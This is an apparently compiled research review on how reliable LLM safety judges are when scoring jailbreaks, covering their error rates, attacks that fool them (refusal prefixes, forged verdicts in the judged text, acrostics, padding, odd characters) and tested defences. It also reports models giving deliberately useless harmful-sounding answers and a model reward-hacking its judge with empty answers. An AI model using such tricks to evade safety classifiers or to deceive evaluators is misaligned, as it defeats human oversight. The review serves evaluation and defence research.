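The researchers released two datasets based on these results. ReliableBench contains the 41 requests whose answers the judges classified most accurately, though their average accuracy on those was still only 70%. A benchmark limited to requests that are easy to judge may also leave out the kinds of harm where a model is weakest. JudgeStressTest contains 971 answers that at most one of the four judges classified correctly. The researchers picked these answers for their difficulty, so a poor score is expected, and the dataset is better suited to comparing new judges than to estimating how often they fail in practice.

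### Samples that include answers judged harmless

Other studies also labelled answers that no judge had flagged, and their results are very different. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six ways of judging jailbreaks on two human-labelled collections. The first contains 400 answers, including refusals, from four older models. HarmBench's classifier matched the human labels on 88.3% of them. The best method, JADES, splits the harmful request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It matched the human labels on 92.3%.

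The second collection leaves out refusals. Only 73 of its 330 answers are successful jailbreaks, so a judge that called every answer a failure would be right 78% of the time. The 85.5% accuracy that Mu reports for JailbreakBench's judging instructions is a modest improvement on that. Precision and the other scores imply that this judge missed about 18 of the 73 successes and wrongly flagged about 30 of the 257 failures as successes.

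Both collections are small, and most of the answers come from models that are several years old. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) checked a judge on answers from newer models. The paper comes from FAR.AI, an AI safety organisation that tests how easily leading models give help with weapons and cyberattacks. The judge consists of three prompts to GPT-5.4 mini, which score how far an answer complies, how relevant it is, and how much of the expected harmful content it contains. An answer counts as a success only if it passes all three.

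Members of the organisation's red team labelled 600 jailbreak attempts, including many that the judge had called failures. The judge agreed with the final labels on 89.0% of them. It wrongly flagged 8 of 354 harmless answers (2.3%) but missed 58 of 246 harmful ones (23.6%). It missed a third of the harmful answers about biology and 11.4% of those about cyberattacks.

This judge errs mainly by missing harm, while the StrongREJECT judge in the audit raised many false alarms. Requiring three passes makes a judge strict about what counts as a success, which probably explains much of the difference.

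The 23.6% miss rate depends on how the answers were sampled, so it is not typical. For Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the two models that jailbreaks often defeated, Timm and colleagues chose roughly equal numbers of answers that the judge had called successes and failures. Of the 206 answers it had called failures, 58 (28%) were successes. If the judge called only 20 of every 100 attempts successes and the same 28% applied to the other 80, it would miss about 22 successes and find about 19, a miss rate above 50%. For Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, the labellers found no successes in 200 randomly chosen attempts, so the sample contained none for the judge to miss.

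The published rates may also make the judge look slightly better than it is. After the first round of labelling, the false negative rate was 28.5%. Reviewers then rechecked the 84 answers where the judge and the labeller disagreed, without knowing either verdict, and changed 18 labels. They didn't recheck the answers where the two agreed, so this step could only reduce the number of errors counted.

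### Seven judges on Chinese answers

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error on a much larger scale in *Who Judges the Judges?*. The researchers, mainly from the Chinese company iFLYTEK and its affiliate SparkShield, wrote 538 risky requests in Chinese and used 21 attack methods, including role-play, encoding and hiding text in other text, to produce 8,877 altered versions. Four large Chinese models answered every request once. Seven dedicated judges classified the 35,508 answers to the altered requests, of which 7,040 were harmful according to the reference labels.

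| Judge | FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| YuFeng-XGuard | 36.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as harmful | 39.8% | 14.9% |
| Qwen3Guard, "disputed" counted as safe | 54.6% | 6.8% |
| MD-Judge | 53.2% | 7.7% |
| PolyGuard | 56.5% | 68.9% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.9% | 8.1% |
| NeMo Guard | 74.3% | 5.7% |
| WildGuard | 76.9% | 3.1% |

Even the judge with the lowest miss rate failed to flag more than a third of the harmful answers, though nobody had altered them to deceive it. Qwen3Guard can also return a third verdict, "disputed", and its two rows show how much its results depend on how an operator treats that verdict.

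PolyGuard flagged harmless answers more often than harmful ones. For each of three role-play jailbreak methods, it flagged at least 98.7% of harmless answers. This may be because it was reacting to the hostile request rather than the answer, but Yang and colleagues did not test that.

The misses are concentrated in certain attack types, such as those that use acrostics, where the first characters of successive lines spell out a message. The judges missed 86% to 99% of the harmful answers when the model had to write an acrostic, and 74% to 99% when it had to extract an answer from one. Yang and colleagues suggest that spreading the harmful words across lines hides the local patterns that judges rely on.

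These two methods produced 1,722 of the 7,040 harmful answers, so they strongly affect the averages. Without them, YuFeng-XGuard's false negative rate would be between 16% and 23%, and Llama Guard 4's between 43% and 50%. Most judges did better on role-play methods. When a request was split into fragments for the model to reassemble, the main problem was false alarms, and the median judge flagged 42% of the harmless answers.

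Disagreement with the reference labels was much higher on altered requests than on the original ones, but that comparison exaggerates the decline in accuracy. Only 39 of the 2,152 answers to the original requests were harmful, compared with a fifth of the answers to the altered requests. A judge that missed half the harmful answers in each set would therefore lose less than one percentage point of accuracy on the original requests and about ten points on the altered ones.

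### How far to trust the Chinese reference labels

Language models supplied most of the reference labels. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each judged every answer. If all three agreed, their label became the reference label. Otherwise, Claude Opus 4.8 decided. Three human experts then checked a random 20% of the unanimous cases, 40% of the two-to-one splits and 80% of the cases where all three labels differed. The experts did not see the models' labels, and their decision replaced the models' in every case they checked.

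None of the four labelling models is among the seven judges, so no judge is tested against labels it helped produce. But people didn't check most of the labels on which the four models agreed, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* gives a reason to worry about agreement between models. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure can miss errors the models share, and they don't report how often the experts overruled the models.

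The human labels are also based on a different standard of harm from the one the judges were built to apply. They follow a company's internal policy, which counts repeating a harmful statement as harmful. In one example, a model translates a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and dismisses talk of its dangers. The reference label is "unsafe", but YuFeng-XGuard classified the translation as safe, which many people would consider correct.

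Some of the misses in the table are therefore differences of definition. Others may occur because the judges handle Chinese poorly, but the study has no English version to test this. The table shows how these judges perform with a policy and language that some of them may not have been designed for, which happens in practice. It is a poor guide to how often they would miss instructions for a serious crime in English.

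### How a search for jailbreaks can exploit a judge's errors

An automated search that uses a judge to recognise successful jailbreaks rewards anything the judge labels "harmful", including harmless text that it misclassifies. A judge attack causes the opposite error, making the judge label harmful text as safe.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* distinguishes two ways an attack can benefit when a judge mistakes harmless answers for harmful ones, neither intended by the methods' designers. Best-of-N generates thousands of answers, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make that mistake. GCG-REINFORCE uses the judge's score to decide how to change the prompt, so it may learn what the judge mistakes for harm. The researchers class PAIR as free of this problem, although they also describe it as revising its prompts with feedback from a judge.

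The effect of volume is easy to calculate. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless answers and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in K attempts is

1 − (1 − f)^K

A judge with a false positive rate of 0.7% would look excellent in an ordinary validation test. But if each request were attempted 100 times, the judge would report jailbreaks on about half the requests, even for a model that never complied.

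In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B without a jailbreak. With one answer per request, a judge based on Qwen3 counted no successes. With 100 answers per request, it counted successes on 50% of the requests. Some of these may be real, because a model that usually refuses can occasionally comply. The researchers had no human labels for the answers, so they can't say how many were false alarms.

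Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at one jailbreak, which translates the request into a language with little training data and translates the answer back. For the model Vicuna, a trained classifier counted the jailbreak as successful on 40 of 50 requests. When they read the 50 answers, they found that 31 translated the request instead of answering it, so at least 21 of the 40 successes were false. The procedure increased the error by generating answers in four languages and passing the highest-scoring one to the classifier. Across all three target models, the jailbreak succeeded 62.7% of the time according to the classifier and 2.7% according to the Qwen3 judge.

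The audit also checked whether answers became more harmful as a search went on. Human ratings stayed roughly flat, which is consistent with a search that was exploiting the judge. But people rated only answers that had already passed the first judge. The researchers point out that this filter removes most refusals, which makes early answers look more harmful than they were. The search may therefore have turned refusals into compliance early on without this appearing in the ratings.

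### Correcting a success rate for precision

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are really harmful. The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* propose multiplying the reported jailbreak success rate by it:

corrected success rate = reported success rate × precision

If a judge detects a successful jailbreak on 80% of requests but only a quarter of those detections are correct, the corrected success rate is 20%. In one comparison of jailbreak methods, best-of-N had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it.

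This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back missed successes. When each request has one answer, multiplying the reported share by the precision gives the share of answers that are both harmful and flagged. That equals the true share times one minus the false negative rate. With a true success rate of 40% and the false negative rate of 23.6% that Timm and colleagues measured, the "corrected" rate would be about 31%. For a strict judge like theirs, which raises few false alarms and misses many successes, the correction would slightly lower an estimate that was already too low.

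Precision also depends on how often the jailbreak works. A judge with a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 2% has a precision of 97% if 40% of the answers are harmful. If only 1% are harmful, its precision is 31%, because false alarms outnumber real detections. A researcher therefore has to measure precision separately for each jailbreak and target model, using human labels for the flagged answers each time.

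When a method produces many answers per request, the number of flagged answers matters too. In the audit, 22% of the labelled answers were harmful. If that rate applied to each flagged answer independently, the chance that a request had at least one harmful answer would be 22% with one flagged answer and 71% with five, and it would take 13 to reach 95%. The researchers therefore recommend collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first. But answers to the same request tend to be similar, so a judge that misclassifies one may misclassify them all, and 13 may be too few.

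### Answers that sound harmful but are useless

The target model can also cause false alarms. Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs*, found that some leading models answer harmful requests with text that sounds dangerous but is subtly wrong or otherwise harmless in practice. These answers fooled all the tested judges that read only the model's output. The tendency to give such answers varied unpredictably, even within a model family, and the researchers found no clear cause. More capable models, however, were better at writing them.

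A benchmark would count such answers as successful jailbreaks and make the model look less safe than it is. They can also mislead an attacker, whose automated search may stop at a useless answer that the judge marked as a success. Panfilov and colleagues could detect the deception reliably only by examining the model's internal activity, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial model.

The human labels in the other studies mostly wouldn't reveal this problem. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* rated whether the model showed an intent to comply, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. Timm and colleagues required enough detail for an expert to check, but did not have experts check it. A judge that flags a convincing fake is therefore correct by both standards, and its measured false positive rate can be low even if many of the answers it flags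 would be useless to a criminal.

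## Why these alterations change the verdict

Most experiments on judges measured how often an alteration changes the verdict, and few were designed to find out why. There are five main explanations, and more than one may be true. One is that judges respond to the usual signs of refusal and harm rather than to the harm itself. It has the most support because researchers have tested it by varying the signs and the content separately. Experiments have only partly tested whether judges act on statements in the judged text and whether added text dilutes the harmful part. There is direct evidence that unusual characters can hide harm, but this explanation applies to few of the attacks described so far. Researchers have also measured judges' overconfidence on unfamiliar text, but its role in these attacks is conjecture.

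### Signs of refusal and harm

A dedicated judge learns from labelled examples. If most of the harmless answers in its training data open with a refusal and most of the harmful ones sound eager or malicious, it can classify them well from these signs alone. A judge that does so will make mistakes when the signs don't match the content, such as when a refusal precedes dangerous instructions.

One way to test this is to change the signs and leave the content alone. Feng and colleagues did this and found that a refusal misled WildGuard far more often than a sentence that didn't refuse. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran a similar test on HarmBench's classifier and three small general-purpose judges, using 596 answers with human labels. The table shows how many harmful answers each judge originally flagged and what share of those it passed after each addition.

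| Judge | Harmful answers flagged | Refusal in front | Pleasantries before and after | Educational framing | Fictional framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 97.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 38.9% | 18.3% | 31.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 17.4% | 83.0% | 46.8% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.9% | 87.5% | 68.8% | 81.2% | 56.2% |

A single refusal misled all three general-purpose judges more often than a longer set of pleasantries did. Two annotators checked 80 of the changed verdicts and, after settling their disagreements, found that all 80 answers were still harmful. In two cases, the refusal had also misled one of the annotators.

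The general-purpose judges' failure rates probably overstate how much a refusal affects a competent judge. The two Qwen models missed most of the harmful answers to begin with, so many of the ones they flagged may have been close to the threshold. The smaller model's rates are based on only 16 answers. Gao also asked these judges whether the answer complied with the request, and a refusal is directly relevant to that question.

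The opposite test removes the harmful content and keeps the signs. In *Confusion is the Final Barrier*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2025) started with 50 harmful questions and answers based on real criminal knowledge. They replaced a growing share of the facts with false ones but kept the malicious-sounding opening and ending. Four language models then judged the answers, each using five published sets of instructions. Replacing up to three quarters of the facts only slightly reduced the share of answers flagged. With every fact replaced, 13 of the 20 combinations of model and instructions still flagged at least 80% of the answers.

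These false alarms don't directly explain why judges miss harm, but they do suggest that an answer's tone can outweigh its content, which would also explain why some judges miss harmful answers rewritten as stories. But the instructions mattered a great deal. Qwen2.5 32B flagged none of the answers with no real facts under one set of instructions and all of them under another. Some of the flags may also be correct if harm includes any attempt to comply, as it does in *A Coin Flip for Safety*.

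*HarmMetric Eval* (2025) reports a similar mistake. General-purpose judges distinguished refusals from harmful answers well, but they overrated answers that promised step-by-step instructions but gave none.

Style also strongly influences judges outside safety. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had judges compare models' answers to ordinary questions, giving an overall preference and a separate rating for each of five criteria. Averaged over four judges, the correlation between a model's style rating and its overall score was 0.999, compared with 0.73 for safety. Rewriting one model's answers in a sarcastic tone reduced its score by 96%, while changing an important fact in each answer reduced it by 13%.

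The correlations are weaker evidence than they look. The same judge gave the style rating and the overall preference together, so one may have influenced the other. Most of the models also had nearly identical safety ratings, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything. The rewriting test is more convincing, although it compared sarcasm throughout the answer with an error in only one fact.

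ShieldGemma caught more harmful answers when Eiras and colleagues put a long refusal after them. That shouldn't happen if a refusal is simply a sign of safety to the judge.

### Commands and reports inside the judged text

A judge's instructions and the text it judges end up in the same input. In the description by Al Masoud and colleagues, the model gives each possible verdict a score based on everything in that input, and the verdict with the highest score wins:

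verdict = the y with the highest S(y | x, C)

Here x is the judged text and C is the context, which includes the developer's instructions. Markers can show where x begins and ends, but the model has to learn to treat the text between them differently. Words in x can therefore influence the scores in ways the developer intended only for words in C.

A judge may obey a command in the text that tells it which verdict to give, or accept a report in the text, such as a statement that another check has already found it safe. A command should never affect the verdict, but a true report could be good evidence. A mail filter, for example, may properly consider an earlier check on the sender. A judge that has learned to ignore commands may therefore still accept a false report.

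Li and colleagues' results for Jev support this distinction. Simple commands got almost no harmful requests past it, while forged verdicts got some phishing emails through. However, Hu and colleagues did change Jev's answers with commands after an automated search, though unsupported opinions that contained no command also changed some answers.

Li and colleagues also tested whether a statement has more influence when placed in the developer's instructions. They moved a claim of prior approval out of the judged text and into the instructions for each question. It got no requests past Jev and at most 7% past the general-purpose judges, no more than it had in the judged text. The researchers point out that the claim had hardly worked there either, so the test can't show whether position matters. That would require moving an attack that already worked.

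Jev receives its questions and the material it judges in separate fields, but the forged verdicts still worked on phishing emails. This separation evidently doesn't stop a judge from treating a false report as evidence.

But judges don't accept everything in their input. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 general-purpose and dedicated judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they were unlikely to change their assessment when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they already treated as safe or harmful. Li and colleagues mention a related finding by Sun and colleagues (2026) that models like Jev followed the name of an answer option rather than its definition. A forged verdict may therefore have the most influence when the judge has no firm assessment of its own, though neither study tested this.

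This explanation is hard to tell apart from the one about surface signs, because a refusal is both a surface sign and an implied claim that the model declined the request. That claim is false if the harmful answer follows. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, additions that made a new claim changed about three times as many verdicts as those that changed only the tone, which suggests that the claim matters. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare a refusal in the model's own voice with a plain statement that the model had refused. If only the first changed the verdict, the judge would be responding to the wording rather than the claim.

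Neither commands nor reports can explain why neutral Wikipedia passages changed some judges' verdicts, or why several judges missed more harm in stories.

### Dilution and cut-off text

Long additions could dilute the harmful passage, making it a smaller share of the judge's input. For example, a 512-token answer followed by 2,000 tokens of padding is only about a fifth of the combined text. The additions could also make the input so long that the software cuts off the part containing the harmful passage, and the judge never receives it.

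The models' token limits make it unlikely that any text was cut off in the experiment by Eiras and colleagues. HarmBench's classifier is a version of Llama 2, which accepts 4,096 tokens. Its performance collapsed with 8,000 characters of padding, or roughly 2,000 tokens, so the answer and the instructions should still have fitted. The other three judges are built on models that accept at least 8,000 tokens. However, the software that runs a model can impose a lower limit, and the researchers say only that they used the default parameters.

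The position of the padding also matters. If the software shortens an overlong input by cutting from the end, it will remove padding there before it reaches the harmful passage. Truncation could still cause a wrong verdict if it removes instructions that come after the answer, or if the software cuts from the beginning instead. Repeating the test while recording exactly what reached the model would show whether truncation was the cause.

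The evidence for dilution is mixed. HarmBench's classifier did far worse with longer padding, as dilution predicts, but the longer padding also contained more refusal text, which could explain the drop. At the shorter length, the classifier did better with padding on both sides of the answer than with padding only after it, even though padding both sides added more text. In the experiment by She and colleagues, adding ten Wikipedia passages changed only slightly more verdicts than adding one.

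Jev's vendor acknowledges that irrelevant material makes Jev less accurate, but gives no figures. The padding test by Li and colleagues included too few borderline requests to show how much this matters. Truncation didn't affect the test, since Jev's documented limit of 64,000 tokens is far above the 16,000 they added.

Dilution and truncation cannot explain why a one-sentence refusal is so effective. Gao gave the judges only the first 512 tokens of each answer, so an added sentence may have pushed the end of a long answer out of the input. But the refusal was shorter than the pleasantries, so it would have pushed out less text, and it still changed more verdicts in all three general-purpose judges. Feng and colleagues' control sentences are also evidence against both explanations, because they had almost no effect on WildGuard.

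### Unusual characters

An ordinary word is often a single token, but unusual characters can split it into fragments. A person may still recognise the word, but the judge receives a sequence that may have been rare in its training data. In a 2025 paper at ICML, a machine-learning conference, Wei and colleagues found that changing the fragments makes judges worse at detecting harmful text, and that this affects open judges more than commercial ones.

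The size of the effect depends on the judge and the kind of change. Two ways of disguising the letters led Jev to pass about a tenth of the requests it had originally flagged, but it passed none when Li and colleagues used lookalike letters. Splitting words into unfamiliar fragments therefore doesn't always hide harm from a judge.

This explanation doesn't apply to refusals, forged verdicts or stories in ordinary English, because none of them changes how the harmful words are spelled. Translating a request does change its tokens, but a judge may instead miss the translated request because it has learned less about harm in that language.

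### Overconfidence on unfamiliar text

A judge learns from its training examples how to classify similar texts, but not necessarily very different ones. Ideally, its confidence would fall on unfamiliar text, and a person could then check the verdict. An overconfident judge instead assigns a high probability to a wrong verdict.

The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error. The researcher sorts the verdicts into groups by confidence, takes the difference between each group's average confidence and its accuracy, and averages the differences:

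calibration error = Σ (group size / total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

If a judge is 95% confident in each of 100 verdicts and 80 are right, its calibration error is 15 percentage points. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured this error for nine dedicated judges in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. The lowest average errors were WildGuard's 14.4 points on requests and MD-Judge's 11.4 points on answers. The researchers consider anything above 10 points poor. On one set of requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard were more than 90% confident in most of their verdicts and tended to be overconfident.

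Some results fit the idea that judges do worse on unfamiliar text. HarmBench's classifier had a calibration error of 15.1 points on answers from HarmBench, but 52.5 on answers from WildGuard's test set. Llama Guard's error ranged from 10.5 to 49.4 points depending on which model wrote the answers. However, WildGuard was slightly better calibrated on HarmBench's answers than on its own test set, so judges aren't always better calibrated on familiar data.

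Liu and colleagues also tested the judges on jailbreak prompts and the resulting answers. Calibration was generally worse on the prompts than on the answers, and the researchers conjecture that this may be because the prompts differ more from ordinary text. WildGuard had a calibration error of 34.9 points on the prompts, despite an F1 score (which combines precision and the share of harmful texts caught) of 92.8%.

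In that example, WildGuard's calibration error on jailbreaks came mostly from underconfidence. An F1 score of 92.8% is possible only if at most about 13% of the verdicts are wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong verdicts. At least 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from verdicts that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

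No experiment here shows that overconfidence causes judge attacks to succeed. Calibration describes how well a judge's confidence matches its accuracy, so a poorly calibrated judge can still give the right verdict. Liu and colleagues show that an operator can't rely on high confidence to identify correct verdicts. High confidence also doesn't make a verdict hard to change. In Gao's experiment, an automated search with full access to HarmBench's classifier changed 21 of 30 confident and correct detections.

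Unfamiliarity also does not explain some errors on unaltered answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that, for Llama 3.1 8B, answers to plain requests were among the hardest to judge, even though one would expect jailbreaks to produce stranger text. But the audit included only answers that another judge had flagged, so these may not have been typical.

Unfamiliarity also doesn't explain the direction of the errors. If unfamiliar text were the only problem, a judge should call some safe answers harmful and some harmful answers safe, but padding made WildGuard call every answer safe. Overconfidence doesn't explain all the successful attacks either. When the user asked only for a general explanation, Jev classified a few harmful requests as safe, all with low confidence.

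### Clear rules and overall judgements

None of the five explanations directly predicts that forged verdicts would fail on harmful requests but work on some phishing emails. Li and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the task. If so, the reason may be that a forged verdict can't remove a forbidden subject from a request, while a judge weighing a whole email can count the verdict as one more piece of evidence that the email is safe.

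Jev's documentation offers some support, since it says the model answers each question exactly as written. Such a judge would keep flagging a harmful request regardless of the surrounding text. The researchers think this literal reading also contributes to Jev's many false alarms.

A simpler possibility is that the judge was less certain about the emails than about the requests. Suppose that the judge flags anything with a probability of harm above 50%, and that a forged verdict reduces the odds of harm by a factor of five in both tasks. A request with a 98% probability of harm has odds of 49 to 1, which fall to 9.8 to 1, or 91%, so the judge still flags it. An email with a 70% probability of being phishing has odds of about 2.3 to 1, which fall to 0.47 to 1, or 32%, so it passes. The same reduction in odds would then produce almost no successes on clear requests and many on uncertain emails.

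The differences between judges fit this account. The three GLM judges detected more of the unaltered phishing emails than Jev and the two GPT judges did, and the combined forgery fooled them less often. They may have been more certain about the emails they flagged. But the GLM judges belong to one family of models and could share some other advantage.

Both accounts are conjecture, because Li and colleagues tested the forgeries on only two tasks and didn't match the cases by how certain the judges were. The task can't explain everything, since judges reacted very differently to the same alteration of the same emails. Adding one sentence that gave each email an innocent purpose made Llama Guard 3 miss most of the phishing it had caught before, but didn't make Jev miss any.

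## Defences that have been tested

Defences against judge attacks change the judged text, the judge's instructions or the judge itself. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents the widest comparison. The current version of its testing framework, RobustJudge, covers 15 attack methods, eight defences and 13 models.

### What RobustJudge measures

RobustJudge tests judges on eight tasks, in which they assess translations and summaries of ordinary text, three kinds of coding work, and answers to questions in logic, mathematics and professional knowledge. For each item, the researchers had a small language model write a deliberately poor answer and checked by hand that it was poor. An attack alters this answer to make the judge rate it more highly. The judge either scores the answer from 1 to 10 or compares it with a good reference answer.

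All eight RobustJudge tasks test judgments of quality, not safety. At least one later paper credits the study with showing that a judge can pass 100% of harmful answers as safe, but the study contains no such result. The figure matches what Eiras and colleagues recorded for WildGuard. RobustJudge's percentages don't apply to safety judges, but its framework is still useful here because many of its attacks put instructions or false claims inside the judged text, as some attacks on safety judges do.

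When the judge gives a mark, the researchers calculate

net change = 0.1 × (mark after − mark before) − (quality after − quality before)

An automated measure scores the quality of the answer itself from 0 to 1, so an alteration that really improves the answer doesn't automatically count as an attack. An attack succeeds if the change in the judge's mark, net of the change in quality, is above zero. This is a low bar, because one extra mark out of ten is enough if the quality score stays the same, and no extra marks are needed if the added text lowers the quality score.

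The strongest attack, which combined several simpler ones, succeeded 94.6% of the time by this standard when judges marked translations. When judges had to choose between the altered answer and the reference, they failed to choose the reference 51.1% of the time, though that figure includes any mistakes they would have made without an attack.

Judges were easiest to mislead on summaries and code generation, where the average failure rate in comparisons was between 62% and 74%. The rate was between 28% and 31% on logic, mathematics and knowledge questions. Li, Xu and colleagues think this is because those questions have clearer standards of correctness. Li, Huang and colleagues gave much the same explanation for why Jev was robust on harmful requests but weak on phishing.

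### Eight defences on one task

The researchers compared the defences on translation only, averaging the results over six language directions.

Three of the defences screen the text before the judge reads it. A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how unpredictable the text is and blocks anything above a threshold, which should catch strings of odd characters. A second version of the filter checks five sentences at a time, so that a long normal text doesn't mask a short strange passage. A model-based detector uses a language model to check whether the text is meant to change the judge's task.

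Re-tokenisation randomly splits words into smaller tokens than usual. The spelling stays the same, but an attack that depends on an exact sequence of tokens may stop working.

The other four defences change the judge's prompt. The first puts markers around the judged text. The second states the judge's task both before and after the text. The third warns the judge that the text may try to change the task. The fourth separates instructions from text with a fixed structure and removes imitations of the structure's markers. It adapts a method called StruQ but leaves out that method's special training.

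In the table, "normal behaviour kept" means the share of ordinary texts that a screening defence let through. For the other defences, it means how well the defence preserved the judge's marks for ordinary texts.

| Defence | Attack success | Normal behaviour kept | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 100% | None |
| Re-tokenisation | 16.8% | 29.7% | None |
| Perplexity filter | 27.7% | 43.3% | Two scoring passes |
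| Perplexity filter in sections | 21.7% | 40.0% | One pass per section, plus one |
| Model-based detector | 27.3% | 66.7% | One model call |
| Markers around the text | 61.1% | 93.4% | None |
| Task repeated | 63.8% | 92.2% | None |
| Warning | 61.8% | 93.0% | None |
| StruQ adaptation | 59.8% | 84.1% | None |

(The undefended rate follows from the reductions that the researchers report. For the StruQ adaptation, the matching undefended rate was 66.3%.)

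Markers, reminders and warnings left most of the judge's normal behaviour intact but didn't reduce attack success. The StruQ adaptation reduced it by 6.5 percentage points on average, but the reduction varied so much between language directions that it could be due to chance.

Re-tokenisation stopped the most attacks and did the most damage, possibly for the same reason. If broken-up words make every text look poor, the judge will give low marks to attacked and ordinary texts alike, and an attack that aims for high marks will fail. A safety judge, however, might classify text it can't read well as either harmful or safe, so the 16.8% is weak evidence that re-tokenisation would protect one.

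The screening defences are more promising, but they block far too many ordinary texts. If 100 of 10,000 texts contained an attack, about 60 of the attacks would succeed without a defence. The model-based detector would prevent about 32 of those 60 but also block about 3,300 of the 9,900 ordinary texts.

Li, Xu and colleagues average the two main columns, the attack success rate and the share of normal behaviour lost, into one risk score. The model-based detector has the lowest score of the eight defences, at 30.3%. A judge with no defence would score 29.9% by the same formula, so none of the eight improves on having no defence on this measure. An operator who fears attacks more than false alarms could reasonably give the attack success rate more weight.

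### The wording of the judge's instructions

Replacing the whole prompt template made a much bigger difference than adding a warning to it. The researchers tested four small judges on translation comparisons, using three widely used templates and three attacks. On average, Llama 3.1 8B failed in 1.1% of comparisons with one template, 13.0% with another and 42.8% with the third. Under one attack, its failure rate ranged from 0% to 73.3%.

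No template was best for every judge. The one that worked well for Llama was the worst for Mistral 7B, which failed in 61.7% of comparisons with that template and 40.3% with its best one. A developer who copies a template that was robust for a different model may therefore get a weaker judge.

Li, Xu and colleagues also searched for a better template. They divided templates into six components, including the judge's role, the criteria and the rating format. Starting from a published template, they replaced one component at a time and kept whichever version failed least often. To save money, they searched with one judge (OpenChat 3.5), one attack and one pair of languages, then tested the resulting template more widely.

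With the new template, the average failure rate fell to 17.5% for Mistral 7B and 3.6% for Qwen2.5 7B, lower than with any of the three published templates. But OpenChat, the judge used for the search, failed in 6.1% of comparisons with the new template, compared with 2.1% and 3.1% with two of the published ones. These figures, from the researchers' own table, contradict their claim that the new template consistently outperforms the existing ones.

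With the new template, the judge must write its own translation before comparing the two it was given, and then explain its choice. This makes each judgement longer and more expensive. The method is also hard to use for judging safety, because the judge would have to write its own response to the harmful request.

A more natural change for safety judges misled by refusals and disclaimers is to tell them that a disclaimer doesn't make a harmful answer safe. The evidence for this is indirect and mixed. The general warning in RobustJudge didn't help, and the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested tended to apply their own standard of safety. But some of Yan and colleagues' judges gave very different verdicts under different instructions.

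The instruction would add only a few tokens to each call, but it covers only one kind of alteration. It would probably help little with a judge that misses harm in a story or accepts a forged verdict.

### Testing a defence against someone who knows about it

The attacks in RobustJudge were not designed to get past the eight defences. Li, Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave for later a harder test, called adaptive testing, in which the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack around it.

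Someone who wrote an attack before a defence existed had no reason to avoid what the defence detects. For example, a perplexity filter catches strings of random characters, but an attacker who knows about the filter can write fluent English instead. Testing the filter only with older attacks would make it look stronger than it is.

Ehghaghi and colleagues cite Nasr and colleagues (2025), who adapted their attacks to 12 recent defences of language models and got past them more than 90% of the time, although almost no successful attacks had been reported in the original tests.

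RobustJudge tested PAI-Judge, a judging service sold by Alibaba, on one flawed answer. Five standard attacks barely changed the answer's marks. The researchers then ran an automated search that used the service's marks as feedback, and combined the result with irrelevant text. The answer's overall mark rose as high as about 8 out of 10, though its errors remained. With only one answer tested, and a mark that rose and fell with the length of the added text, the case shows only that the standard attacks understated how far the service's marks could be raised.

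An attacker can keep trying without making any clever changes. If each attempt against re-tokenisation had an independent 16.8% chance of success, an attacker who made ten attempts would have an 84% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, so the true figure may be lower, but a persistent attacker may still get past a defence that stops most single attempts.

An attacker might defeat almost any defence with enough attempts, so the effort required also matters. Ehghaghi and colleagues propose reporting how much computation an attack needs to reach a 50% success rate. In their tests of target models, moving from the smallest to the largest version of Qwen2.5 multiplied the computation needed by 20 for a search that requires access to the model's internals, but by only 2.8 for ready-made jailbreak templates. An adaptive test can therefore also overstate a defence's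 strength if it includes only attacks that need a lot of computation. Against Jev, even a full search took little time or computation.

### Training the judge on misleading examples

A developer can also collect texts that mislead a judge, label them correctly and train the judge on them. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, but the judges they trained check whether an answer to a question matches a known correct answer, not whether a text is safe.

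The researchers noticed the flaw when a model they were training stopped solving problems and wrote only a short phrase of the kind that introduces a solution. It had learned to do this because the judge accepted such phrases as correct. They then tested other judges with ten nearly empty answers, including single punctuation marks. On average, GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time, Qwen2.5 72B 66.8% and Llama 3 70B 80.6%.

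To fix this, the researchers added 20,000 misleading answers to an existing set of 160,000 labelled ones. For each addition, they had a language model write a solution, kept only the first sentence and labelled it incorrect. They made sure the additions included none of the ten test phrases. They then trained two judges, called Master-RMs, on the combined set. The smaller judge accepted the nearly empty answers 0.1% of the time and the larger 0.8%.

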